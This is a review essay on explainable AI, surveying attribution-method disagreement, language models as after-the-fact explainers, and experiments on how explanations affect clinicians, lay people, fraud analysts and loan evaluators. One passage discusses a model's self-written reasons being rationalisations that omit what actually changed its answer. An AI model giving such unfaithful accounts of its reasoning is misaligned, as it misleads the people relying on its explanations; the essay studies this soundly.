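The first answer is more faithful to the formula, since the model never uses missed payments. But treating inputs as independent means running the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as a maxed-out card with no missed payments, and a complicated model's output on these may be meaningless. The second answer avoids this problem but attributes some of the prediction to an input the model ignores.

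Small differences between methods are therefore normal. Durak and colleagues advise investigating large ones, such as when one heat map marks a mass in the lung and another marks the edge of the image. They advise against picking the explanation that matches clinical intuition, because an explanation chosen that way can only confirm what the clinician already thought.

### Clinicians shown conflicting explanations

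Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The participants saw alerts warning that two patients were about to get worse. Each alert came with two lists of three main factors, produced by different explanation methods. For one patient, one list put the vital sign that had set off the alarm first, while the other left it out. For the other patient, both lists included the vital sign that had set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

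The conflict didn't worry the clinicians much, provided the alert was accurate. Several said they would assess the patient anyway, and a senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. This attitude is sensible when the alert only prompts someone to see the patient, but it would be less so if clinicians used the list to choose which treatment to start.

Clinicians also tended to trust explanations that agreed with their own reasoning, a habit that Durak and colleagues warn against. One senior doctor preferred a list because "it fits with my ground truth". Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose two correct alerts, so the interviews can't show how conflicting reasons affect clinicians when the alert is false. The 14 participants were looking at a prototype on a screen, so the interviews are also better evidence of attitudes than of behaviour on a ward.

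### Written explanations

A hospital might ask a language model to explain another model's diagnosis. The language model receives the scan and the diagnosis but not the computation that produced the diagnosis, so it can only give a plausible reason. More medical knowledge will make that reason more plausible, but the reason still will not describe what the other model did.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two credit models with 24 inputs each. They gave three language models a borrower's data, the predicted risk and the actual outcome, and asked them to name the four inputs that had mattered most to the prediction. On average, between 6% and 23% of the language models' choices were in the credit model's top four, as measured by its weights or by SHAP. Choosing at random would give 4/24, or 17%. Adding two worked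 examples to the instructions raised the range to between 18% and 52%.

When Geng and colleagues gave the language models the correct ranking and asked them only to copy it, the models reproduced it exactly in all but one of 3,000 outputs. The exception changed a count of late payments over the past two years to a count over the past two months, a difference that could matter to a rejected applicant. A language model can therefore pass on an attribution that another method has calculated, although copying a list is easier than putting it into sentences without adding a false cause. Stronger language models than the three tested are now available. They may guess better, but they would still be guessing unless they could run the credit model on altered inputs, as LIME does.

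When a model writes reasons for its own answer, they come from the same network that computed the answer, but nothing guarantees that they describe how it did so. Durak and colleagues warn that such text may be a rationalisation after the fact, but do not estimate how often it is. To measure that, researchers have to change something in the input and check whether the stated reasons mention it. For example, they could add a note to the request that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia. If the diagnosis switches to pneumonia and the stated reasons mention only shadows on the lung, the text has left out what changed the answer. The resulting omission rate would apply to that kind of hint, and could be quite different for a scanner artefact or a patient's age.

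### Imperfect explanations as a monitoring signal

All these faults can arise by accident, and people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

A monitoring program may still be able to use a poor attribution method, much as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high can still show that a fever is rising. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) take no position on whether explanations make models transparent, and treat them as signals to use alongside other checks.

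Attributions can help detect distribution shift only if they change when the model's behaviour does. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if a method doesn't respond to a change, you can reject it for any task that depends on that change. LeGrad's maps stayed the same while the diagnoses changed, so they would have been a poor way to detect the change.

Attributions must also be stable when nothing important has changed. Random noise does well on the randomisation test but would be useless for monitoring. In practice, retraining a model can also change its attributions. Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice on the same X-rays, from different random starting points, and compared the attribution maps. For collapsed lungs, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the method, where 1 means identical. A hospital that retrains its model therefore needs new reference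 maps, or it may mistake the effects of retraining for a shift in its patients. It must also keep the explanation method and the baseline fixed.

The randomisation test changes the model and keeps the image, whereas in a distribution shift the data change and the model usually stays the same. A method can therefore pass the test and still respond poorly to new data. Cedro and Chlebus ran a test closer to a distribution shift by scrambling the pixels of pet photographs, and they found that most gradient-based maps changed little. SHAP values for a linear credit score avoid this problem because, by their formula, they change whenever the inputs do. However, they also change when the applicants are different but the score still works as well as before.

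## How explanations change clinicians' trust and diagnoses

Unlike monitoring programs, clinicians use explanations to decide whether to believe one prediction about one patient. Many experiments have tested whether explanations help with this, but the design of many of them makes their results hard to interpret.

In *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (2018), one of the first tests of SHAP on doctors, Lundberg and colleagues built a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen is likely to drop during an operation. It shows the risk and uses SHAP to list the factors that raise or lower it. Anaesthetists predicted these drops better with the system than without it, and Lundberg and colleagues estimated that it could raise the share doctors anticipate from 15% to 30%. But no group saw the risk without the explanations,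 so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from the SHAP values. Haag's meta-analysis suggests that they probably contributed little.

Later experiments filled this gap by showing people the prediction both with and without an explanation.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The participants judged the same 65 images in each of the three stages. Sonographers normally measure the head and look the result up on a growth chart. They are not trained to judge age by eye, as they had to here, so you would expect them to rely heavily on the model.

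The model estimates a fetus's age by comparing parts of the new image with parts of its training images. The explanation showed the clinician the four main comparisons, with heat maps marking the matching areas. It amounted to "this fetus is 30 weeks old because it looks like this other 30-week fetus". Faithfulness is less of a concern than with most heat maps because the comparisons are part of the model's own calculation. The four shown accounted for 80% of that calculation on average.

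| | No model | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The predictions made a large difference, but the only significant effect of the explanations was a small increase in clinicians' confidence. The explanations did not make clinicians measurably more accurate or better at choosing when to follow the model. Trust may have fallen, as agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but this change was just short of significance (p = 0.084).

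They would also have done better by copying the model, whose average error was 9.4 days. In the final stage, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance.

With explanations, six clinicians' average errors fell, by up to 7.1 days, and four clinicians' rose, by up to 4.6 days. Some of this variation is noise. Two clinicians gave estimates within the model's two-week range on every image in both stages, and their average errors still changed by about a day or less. The ten individual changes give a 95% confidence interval for the average effect that runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the study is too small to show whether explanations help with this task.

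The explanations' effects on individual clinicians are more instructive. One clinician went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to agreeing on 98%, and that clinician's error fell by 7.1 days. Another went from 97% to 69%, and the error rose by 4.4 days. The second clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and had stopped revealing the predictions. Because the model was usually better than the clinicians, following it more or less often was enough to change their error, even if they learned nothing about when it was right. With a bad model, the same two reactions would have had the opposite results.

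That can't be the full explanation, though, because a third clinician also improved by 7.1 days while agreement with the model rose only from 29% to 37%. This clinician said the explanations suggested where to look in the image, although they were sometimes "completely off". Using explanations to guide attention sounds closer to what their advocates intend.

Clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve (a correlation of 0.74), but they gave these ratings afterwards. Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about them beforehand, including their age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not use these findings to decide whom to show explanations to.

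### Diagnosing melanoma

Trust did rise in a larger experiment on skin cancer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, to decide whether magnified photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each clinician judged the same 15 images in three rounds at least two weeks apart, first without help, then with the model's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and an explanation.

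The explanation used the dermatologists' own vocabulary. It named features such as black dots at the edge of the lesion and outlined where the model had found them. The model looks for these features first and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that suggest it, so the named features really do determine the diagnosis. (Whether the network detects "black dots" by looking at black dots is another matter.)

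Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 66.2% without help to 72.3% with the diagnosis. It was 73.2% when clinicians also saw the explanation, but this further increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the explanations raised clinicians' average trust in the model's diagnoses from about 6.7 to 6.95 on a ten-point scale, a statistically significant increase of about 3.5%. The paper reports the increase as 17.52%, which makes the effect sound bigger than it was. That figure is presumably an average of the percentage changes in individual ratings, a method that exaggerates increases. For example, if a clinician's trust goes from 2 to 4 on one image and from 4 to 2 on another, the method gives a 25% gain even though average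 trust has not changed.

Judging only by the model's confidence, the added trust seems to have gone to wrong predictions as readily as to right ones. The explanations used the words "strong evidence" for features the model was sure of and "some evidence" for the others. If clinicians had used these labels to decide when to trust the model, they would have given lower ratings to uncertain predictions, which had no features labelled "strong evidence". Without explanations, their trust ratings were 6.74 for confident predictions and 6.67 for uncertain ones. With explanations, the ratings were 6.95 and 6.96, so trust in the uncertain predictions rose at least as much.

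If the model's uncertain predictions are right nearly as often as its confident ones, it is reasonable for the clinicians to trust both equally. But then the confidence labels were not much use as a guide to trust.

Trust depended far more on whether the clinician agreed with the model's diagnosis. The average trust rating was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they didn't. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was also somewhat higher if the model named the same features the clinician had picked earlier (a correlation of 0.23). Doctors in the Australian intensive care interviews likewise preferred reasons that matched their own. Judging advice by whether it matches one's own view helps least in the cases that matter most, when the clinician is wrong and the model is either right or makes the same mistake.

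The clinicians also followed the model slightly more often with explanations, on 79.5% of images compared with 77.1% without them. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it 67.9% of the time with explanations and 63% without. Explanations are supposed to reduce agreement with wrong predictions, but this increase of about five percentage points could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9.

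A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result for accuracy. It tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they each judged images of eight melanomas and eight moles, first with only the model's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013), or slightly under half an extra correct image per dermatologist. The rise was significant among the 51 dermatologists tracked by webcam, but not among the 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker.

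Chanda and colleagues give three possible reasons why explanations improved accuracy this time. The new model was more accurate, the dermatologists only had to diagnose, and the display showed only the explanation the model was most confident about, whereas the earlier display had included weaker ones. The last reason, if correct, seems the most useful to designers. But all the dermatologists saw the explanations second, on images they had already judged, so practice may account for some of the improvement, as in Nicolson and colleagues' study.

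The eye tracking suggests that clinicians look more closely at an image when they disagree with a model. Without explanations, the dermatologists' eyes came to rest 14.2 times per image when they agreed with the diagnosis and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With explanations, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. Disagreement therefore added five or six of these fixations in both conditions, or less than two seconds at about 0.3 seconds each. The explanations gave the dermatologists more to look at but barely changed how much extra attention they paid when they disagreed. For cases where the model was wrong, there was no significant difference between the two conditions.

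The follow-up didn't ask about trust, so it can't show whether the more accurate dermatologists trusted the model more or just saw more.

### Lay people and doctors with four displays

The experiments above gave everyone the conditions in the same order. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, avoided this by randomly assigning each participant to one of four displays:

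- The prediction and the model's confidence, with no explanation.
- A heat map, made with Grad-CAM.
- Similar images with the same diagnosis.
- A written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

Half of the study's design varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some made a decision first and reconsidered it after seeing the answer, while others saw the answer from the start. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

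The 623 lay participants had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly ten and wrong on two. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The changes for each display, in percentage points, were:

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
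| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more whatever it predicted, so they did the most good when it was right and the most harm when it was wrong. In one case the AI labelled a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and the written explanation was that one half didn't match the other. This is a textbook sign of melanoma, and a person without medical training has no way of knowing that it can also occur in a harmless mole.

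The differences between displays in the table's first column are not significant, so the study doesn't establish that written explanations beat a bare prediction overall. The evidence that they did extra harm when the AI was wrong is slightly stronger. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues put the additional loss from written explanations, compared with the prediction alone, at 4.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3, which only just excludes zero. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI news article on the published version, Xu gives the same gain of about 13% and loss of about 21%.

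The quality of the written explanations seems to have mattered surprisingly little, and readers evidently responded more to a fluent reason than to its content. Three dermatologists scored every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people with written explanations still gained about 12 points more than those with heat maps and 9 points more than those with similar images.

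The overall gain of 7.7 points depends on the AI being right ten times out of twelve: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7. If it is right on a share p of images, and people go on reacting in the same way, the gain is

13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

which reaches zero when p is about 61%. Below that, people would do better without the AI. At 40% accuracy, the written explanations would cost them 7.3 points and the prediction alone 5.3. These are rough numbers, given the uncertainty in the table, but they show what a distribution shift could do. The display that looks best on the day of the launch could be the worst one to have on the screen after the model has deteriorated.

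Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, asking them to look at 12 photographs of skin conditions and type the three most likely diagnoses for each. Without help, their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. The AI, which was right in about 79% of cases, raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

Doctors improved most when shown the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least when shown written explanations (17.7 points). *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's article for MIT News, reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. The averages support this, but there were only about 38 doctors per display and the 8.1-point difference is not significant (p = 0.268). The confidence interval for written explanations, compared with the prediction alone, runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. A hospital would be mistaken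 to add explanations to its software or remove them because of this comparison.

Written explanations may also have made doctors' confidence a better indication of their accuracy (the correlation was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI). If this holds up, it would be valuable, because doctors could better judge when to ask a colleague.

The main result for the doctors is that wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise: a doctor can check the AI's reasons against what they know, while a lay person has little to check them against. This explanation is plausible, but the difficulty of the task may also have contributed to the result. The doctors got only 11.5% of diagnoses right on their own, so their accuracy could not fall much. Wrong predictions could have moved most of them from one wrong diagnosis to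 another without changing their accuracy. The lay participants started at about 70%, so a drop in their accuracy could be much larger.

To account for the difference in difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They counted participants as deferential if they got cases right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students than among the doctors, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 13.0. Experience therefore probably protects people somewhat, but the measure is imperfect. When a task has hundreds of possible answers, someone can reject the AI's wrong diagnosis, give a different wrong one and still count as deferential.

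Showing the AI's answer first had less effect than accounts of the study suggest. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for lay people (p = 0.65) and for doctors (p = 0.57). The share of deferential lay participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant for any display. Among doctors shown written explanations, the share was 19 points higher, and Xu told Columbia DBMI that deference was particularly strong in this group. But each of the eight combinations of display and order had only about 19 doctors, so 19 points is three or four people. Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's is still a sensible precaution, because it takes little effort and preserves an independent opinion to compare with the model's.

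### What the reviews found

The results of these experiments conflict on trust, as do those in the rest of the literature. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found ten that measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no clear effect in three, and increased or decreased it depending on the explanation in two. The smallest study had two physicians, and another didn't report how many people took part.

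The largest study, by Liu and colleagues, surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who thought an AI's results were more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it, but this is only a correlation between two opinions. Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays with and without marked regions, and the marks didn't noticeably change their trust. The marks did help emergency and internal medicine doctors diagnose more accurately, but not radiologists, presumably because they already knew where to look.

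Rosenbacke and colleagues note that none of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would have been right. Counting the five increases in trust as successes therefore assumes that the clinicians trusted the model too little to begin with.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is a larger, more recent review that looks more favourable. It collected 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase. Of the 34 that measured diagnosis or other decisions, 23 reported an improvement.

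But some of those improvements came from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. In one study in the second count, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI (82.5% accuracy), then with its predictions (87.7%), and then with heat maps added (88.5%). Ud Din and colleagues list the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although they say elsewhere that the gain from adding heat maps, the only explanation used, was not significant. When the heat maps led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

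Results were also worse in the studies that looked for harm. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Explanations helped in two, made things worse in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one. In one of the two negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases, even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases it got wrong. Both positive studies designed their explanations to make clinicians question the model's predictions. One gave evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases and left the comparison to the clinician. Both were small, with 10 and 16 participants, so the approach is promising rather than established.

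The median study in the review had only ten clinicians, and about 60% of the studies were at high risk of bias by the reviewers' criteria, which automatically include any study with fewer than ten. Given how much the clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study varied, an experiment with ten clinicians would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the true average improvement were more than four days. That is over half of the 7.8-day improvement that the prediction itself produced. Most explanations probably have a much smaller effect, so studies this small will usually miss a modest benefit or harm. Any significant effects they do find will tend to be overestimates.

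### Explanations in clinical use

All of these participants knew they were in a study, and none had other patients waiting. Four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed tested explanations in real or nearly real care. In one, 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while they were interpreting chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so the heat maps were evidently not enough to make busy doctors act on predictions that could have helped them. Another of the four studies, at three centres, reported better diagnoses. In six hospitals, clinicians using ultrasound in pregnancy judged explanations that outlined the anatomy to be useful in 72.4% of cases, which is encouraging but is only their opinion.

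Evidence on whether staff look at explanations at all comes mostly from interviews. In a study reviewed by Rosenbacke and colleagues, Naiseh and colleagues interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists and had them think aloud about explanations of an AI's advice on cancer prescriptions. Many of the participants' mistakes in trusting the AI happened because they skipped the explanation or misused it. They skipped it because it would delay the decision, seemed redundant or too complicated, or didn't interest them. At other times they misread it or used it only to confirm what they already thought.

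These habits would make explanations a poor safeguard. Someone who opens an explanation only when looking for support will rarely learn from it that the model is wrong. In a later study by the same group, 41 practitioners accepted recommendations more readily when they came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them spot the incorrect ones. Interviews and think-aloud sessions are good at uncovering reasons like these, but they can't show how often a nurse on a night shift opens the list of factors behind an alert. Measuring that would require click records from the working system.

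An explanation should be most useful when a clinician disagrees with the model. The dermatologists in the eye-tracking experiment did look longer when they disagreed. However, Ud Din and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. The two results are compatible, because doctors can only react to a disagreement they have noticed. Unsafe advice that matches a doctor's own mistake, or arrives before the doctor has formed an opinion, creates no disagreement to prompt a closer look. (A randomised test with deliberately biased models examined this directly in clinicians, and belongs with the discussion of whether people notice a failing model.) What staff do next probably matters more than how long they look. The Australian intensive care staff said they would examine the patient,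 which is likely to reveal more about a doubtful alert than its list of reasons.

Very little is known about how trust changes as clinicians get used to a tool. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians for long enough to learn whether they get better at judging when the model is right, or whether they tire of explanations and stop reading them. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026), 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina discussed a system that predicts whether treatment will stop controlling the virus and uses LIME to explain the risk. They described their trust as conditional and developing over time. They also wanted the system to account for patients' social circumstances, which were central to their own judgments of risk.

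But these were interviews and think-aloud sessions about a mock-up with three example patients. The model wasn't running, and the risk levels shown were illustrative. Participants couldn't see the system succeed or fail, so Wu and colleagues recorded how staff expect to build trust, which may differ from how they would build it in practice.

The ultrasound experiment comes closest to tracking clinicians' attitudes over time, and its result is discouraging. Before they began, the ten clinicians rated their comfort with using such an algorithm in their own practice at 4.3 out of 5. After three sessions, their average error had fallen by more than a third, but their comfort rating had dropped to 3.5.

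## How explanations change the decisions of fraud and credit analysts

Financial firms can put a price on most of their mistakes. A fraudulent order costs a shop the goods, and a default costs a lender whatever the borrower still owes. Experiments in finance can therefore measure whether explanations make decisions more profitable as well as more accurate. Few experiments have done this with professionals, and two that did, both with the same three fraud analysts, produced results that seem to conflict.

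### The first fraud experiment

The analysts check orders for a large online retailer. A model that combines many decision trees gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617. The analysts decide on those in between, plus a few that other rules flag, so they mostly see orders with ambiguous scores. Their screen shows the addresses, the items, the customer's device and the history of the card or account.

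In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts 1,300 past orders in three stages. The analysts first saw only the order details, then also the model's score, and finally the score with an explanation. The explanation listed the six inputs that had moved the score most, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. The lists came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. The researchers chose a set in which about half the orders were fraudulent, so tossing a coin would give 50% accuracy.

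| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders blocked | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

The model's score made the analysts faster, but they were barely more accurate than chance. With explanations, they recovered between half and four fifths of the lost accuracy and were still faster than they had been without the model.

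The evidence for this recovery is weak. No explanation method was significantly better than the score alone. Pooled accuracy across the three methods was 58.3%, and a simple test of the difference from 51.0% gives p ≈ 0.06. That is suggestive, but the analysts had also had more practice by the last stage, which may account for some of the difference.

Part of the drop in accuracy that the explanations seemed to make up for may also be due to chance differences between the samples of orders. Judging by the published error rates, 46% of the orders in the first stage were fraudulent and 53% in the second. The analysts approved about three quarters of the orders in both stages, so they were bound to make more mistakes in the stage with more fraud. If fraudulent and legitimate orders are weighted equally in each stage, the drop shrinks from 11 percentage points to about 7.

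### Percent dollar regret

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment with the same analysts, retailer and explanation methods, run by a team that included four researchers from the first. This time the task was more like the analysts' real job. Only 15% of the orders were fraudulent, the true rate among orders that reach the analysts, and the analysts could pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague instead of deciding it themselves.

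Accuracy is a poor measure of this job. Someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts managed in any part of the experiment. Accuracy also treats a $20 order like a $2,000 one, and a blocked customer like a successful thief. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

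percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

They estimated the amounts from the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts. For an order worth v dollars:

- Approving a legitimate order brings in 4v, made up of the sale itself and 3v in expected future business from the customer.
- Blocking a legitimate order loses 0.8v. There is a 50% chance of losing the sale (0.5v) and a 10% chance of losing the future business (0.1 × 3v = 0.3v).
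- Approving a fraudulent order loses 3v, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.
- Blocking a fraudulent order neither gains nor loses anything.

Suppose two analysts each review the same 20 orders of $100, of which 17 are legitimate and 3 fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in 17 × $400 = $6,800.

| Analyst | Mistakes | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Percent dollar regret |
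|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Blocks two legitimate orders | 90% | 2 × $80 = $160 | 2.4% |
| Lenient | Approves one fraudulent order | 95% | $300 | 4.4% |

The lenient analyst is more accurate but costs the retailer almost twice as much. If the fraudulent order had been worth $1,000, the loss would have been $3,000 and the regret 44%, but accuracy would still have been 95%.

The costs are rough estimates, but the main result doesn't depend on them. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried a wide range of values, including penalties for a missed fraud from one to six times the order's value, and found no significant difference in regret between any of the displays.

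### Real and placebo explanations

The second experiment also included two placebo explanations. One listed six of the model's inputs at random. The other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or whether the price contained a 4. If analysts did as well with the placebos as with the real explanations, any benefit could not come from the real explanations' information about the model.

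The analysts judged 500 orders with each of seven displays. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior colleague takes ten minutes to judge an escalated order and always gets it right. They included those ten minutes in the average time per order. The last column below excludes them to show roughly how long the analysts themselves spent on an order.

| What the analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per order | Seconds without escalation |
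|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 44 |
| Details and score | 8.9 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38 |
| With SHAP | 9.7 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 49 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42 |
| With random inputs | 9.0 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49 |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 53 |

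The score was useful mainly because it saved time. It cut the average time per order from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds, but about 22 of those 28 seconds came from escalating fewer orders and only about six from analysts working faster. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the assumption that an escalation takes ten minutes. The score also raised accuracy significantly, but only because the analysts blocked fewer legitimate orders, which is the cheaper mistake. The change in regret was small and not significant.

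Adding explanations didn't significantly improve regret or accuracy, and it slowed the analysts down. The delay was significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter, at about 15 seconds per order including escalations. Random inputs did about as well as real explanations on every measure of correctness.

The analysts were probably still reading the explanations near the end of the experiment, when the explanations listed random inputs. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had gradually learned to ignore them, because they were faster with random inputs than with SHAP, which came first. But the analysts also escalated fewer orders by then, and without the escalation charge, an order took about as long with random inputs as with SHAP (last column of the table).

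The experiment is too small to establish that explanations have no effect. Each display had only about 75 fraudulent orders. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and about 39% with real explanations, a difference of seven or eight frauds. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a real change of ten percentage points in either direction would matter a great deal to the retailer, and an experiment of this size would usually miss it.

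### Confidence without better decisions

The analysts rated their confidence after each order. They were sure of their decision on 12% of orders when they saw only the order details and on 24% with the score. With explanations, the share rose to 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, although their decisions got no better. Regret was also highest with LIME.

The placebos didn't have this effect. The analysts were about as confident with them as with the score alone, and rated the quality of the information much lower, even though they still had the order details and the score. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions. A manager would therefore learn little about which explanations helped by asking the analysts which ones they found convincing.

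Interviews after the experiment suggest that analysts used the explanations in different ways that the averages don't show. One analyst stopped using the explanations when they didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result. Another read them carefully and checked them against the order. Some of that checking may have happened only because the analysts had fewer orders to review during the experiment than on a normal day.

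Three people are too few to show how common each habit is, although they were the company's entire staff of fraud analysts. The analysts also saw the displays in a fixed order, so practice could have hidden a harm or produced an apparent benefit. Confidence rose least with SHAP, perhaps partly because it was the first explanation shown and the analysts were still getting used to the lists. Unlike at work, the analysts got no feedback on their decisions, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was useful.

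### How far the two studies disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues say the earlier experiment, by Jesus and colleagues, found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues reported no significant gain over the score alone. The benefit of explanations was therefore uncertain in the earlier experiment, and Amarasinghe and colleagues found none in their own.

The results conflict more sharply on the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second. The artificial fraud rate in the first experiment doesn't explain why analysts did worse with the score. Analysts who are used to 15% fraud will approve too many orders when half are fraudulent, but this applies to every stage of that experiment. If you apply its error rates to a mix with 15% fraud, accuracy still falls from 77% to 72% when the analysts see the score,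 and rises to between 78% and 81% with explanations.

The difference between the two experiments seems at least as likely to come from chance as from scores misleading analysts and explanations correcting this. In the first experiment, the analysts who saw only the score blocked 18 of about 92 legitimate orders. If they had blocked seven fewer, the rate would have matched the one in the second experiment, and a difference that small is weak evidence for an effect of scores or explanations.

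The second experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and closer to the real job. Its placebos also make it much harder to attribute any effect of the explanations to their content. The experiment is good evidence that a list of six inputs does not greatly help experienced fraud analysts, but it provides little evidence about less experienced staff or other kinds of explanation.

### Field experiments with loan evaluators

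Two experiments at a microloan company in Asia had more encouraging results. The first, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), varied how much information evaluators had about an applicant, whether they worked with a machine learning model, and whether the model's recommendation came with an explanation. The main outcome was the default rate. *Better together* (2025), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, identifies the company as a microlending platform operating in China.

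Neither extra information nor explanations helped on their own. When evaluators had both, the loans they approved with the model's help defaulted significantly less often than those the model chose alone. Lu and Zhang attribute this to "active rethinking", in which the evaluators connected the new information with details they had overlooked and used both to correct the model. For example, an evaluator might see that the model had counted a recent change of address against an applicant, and then notice that the applicant had moved for a better-paid job.

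An evaluator can lower the default rate by rejecting more people, so a lower rate doesn't always mean better decisions. Lu and Zhang also found that predictions became more accurate and that gaps between men and women shrank, so the evaluators probably weren't just being stricter. But unlike the fraud experiments, which measured the effect of the explanation, the comparison with the model alone measures what the human adds.

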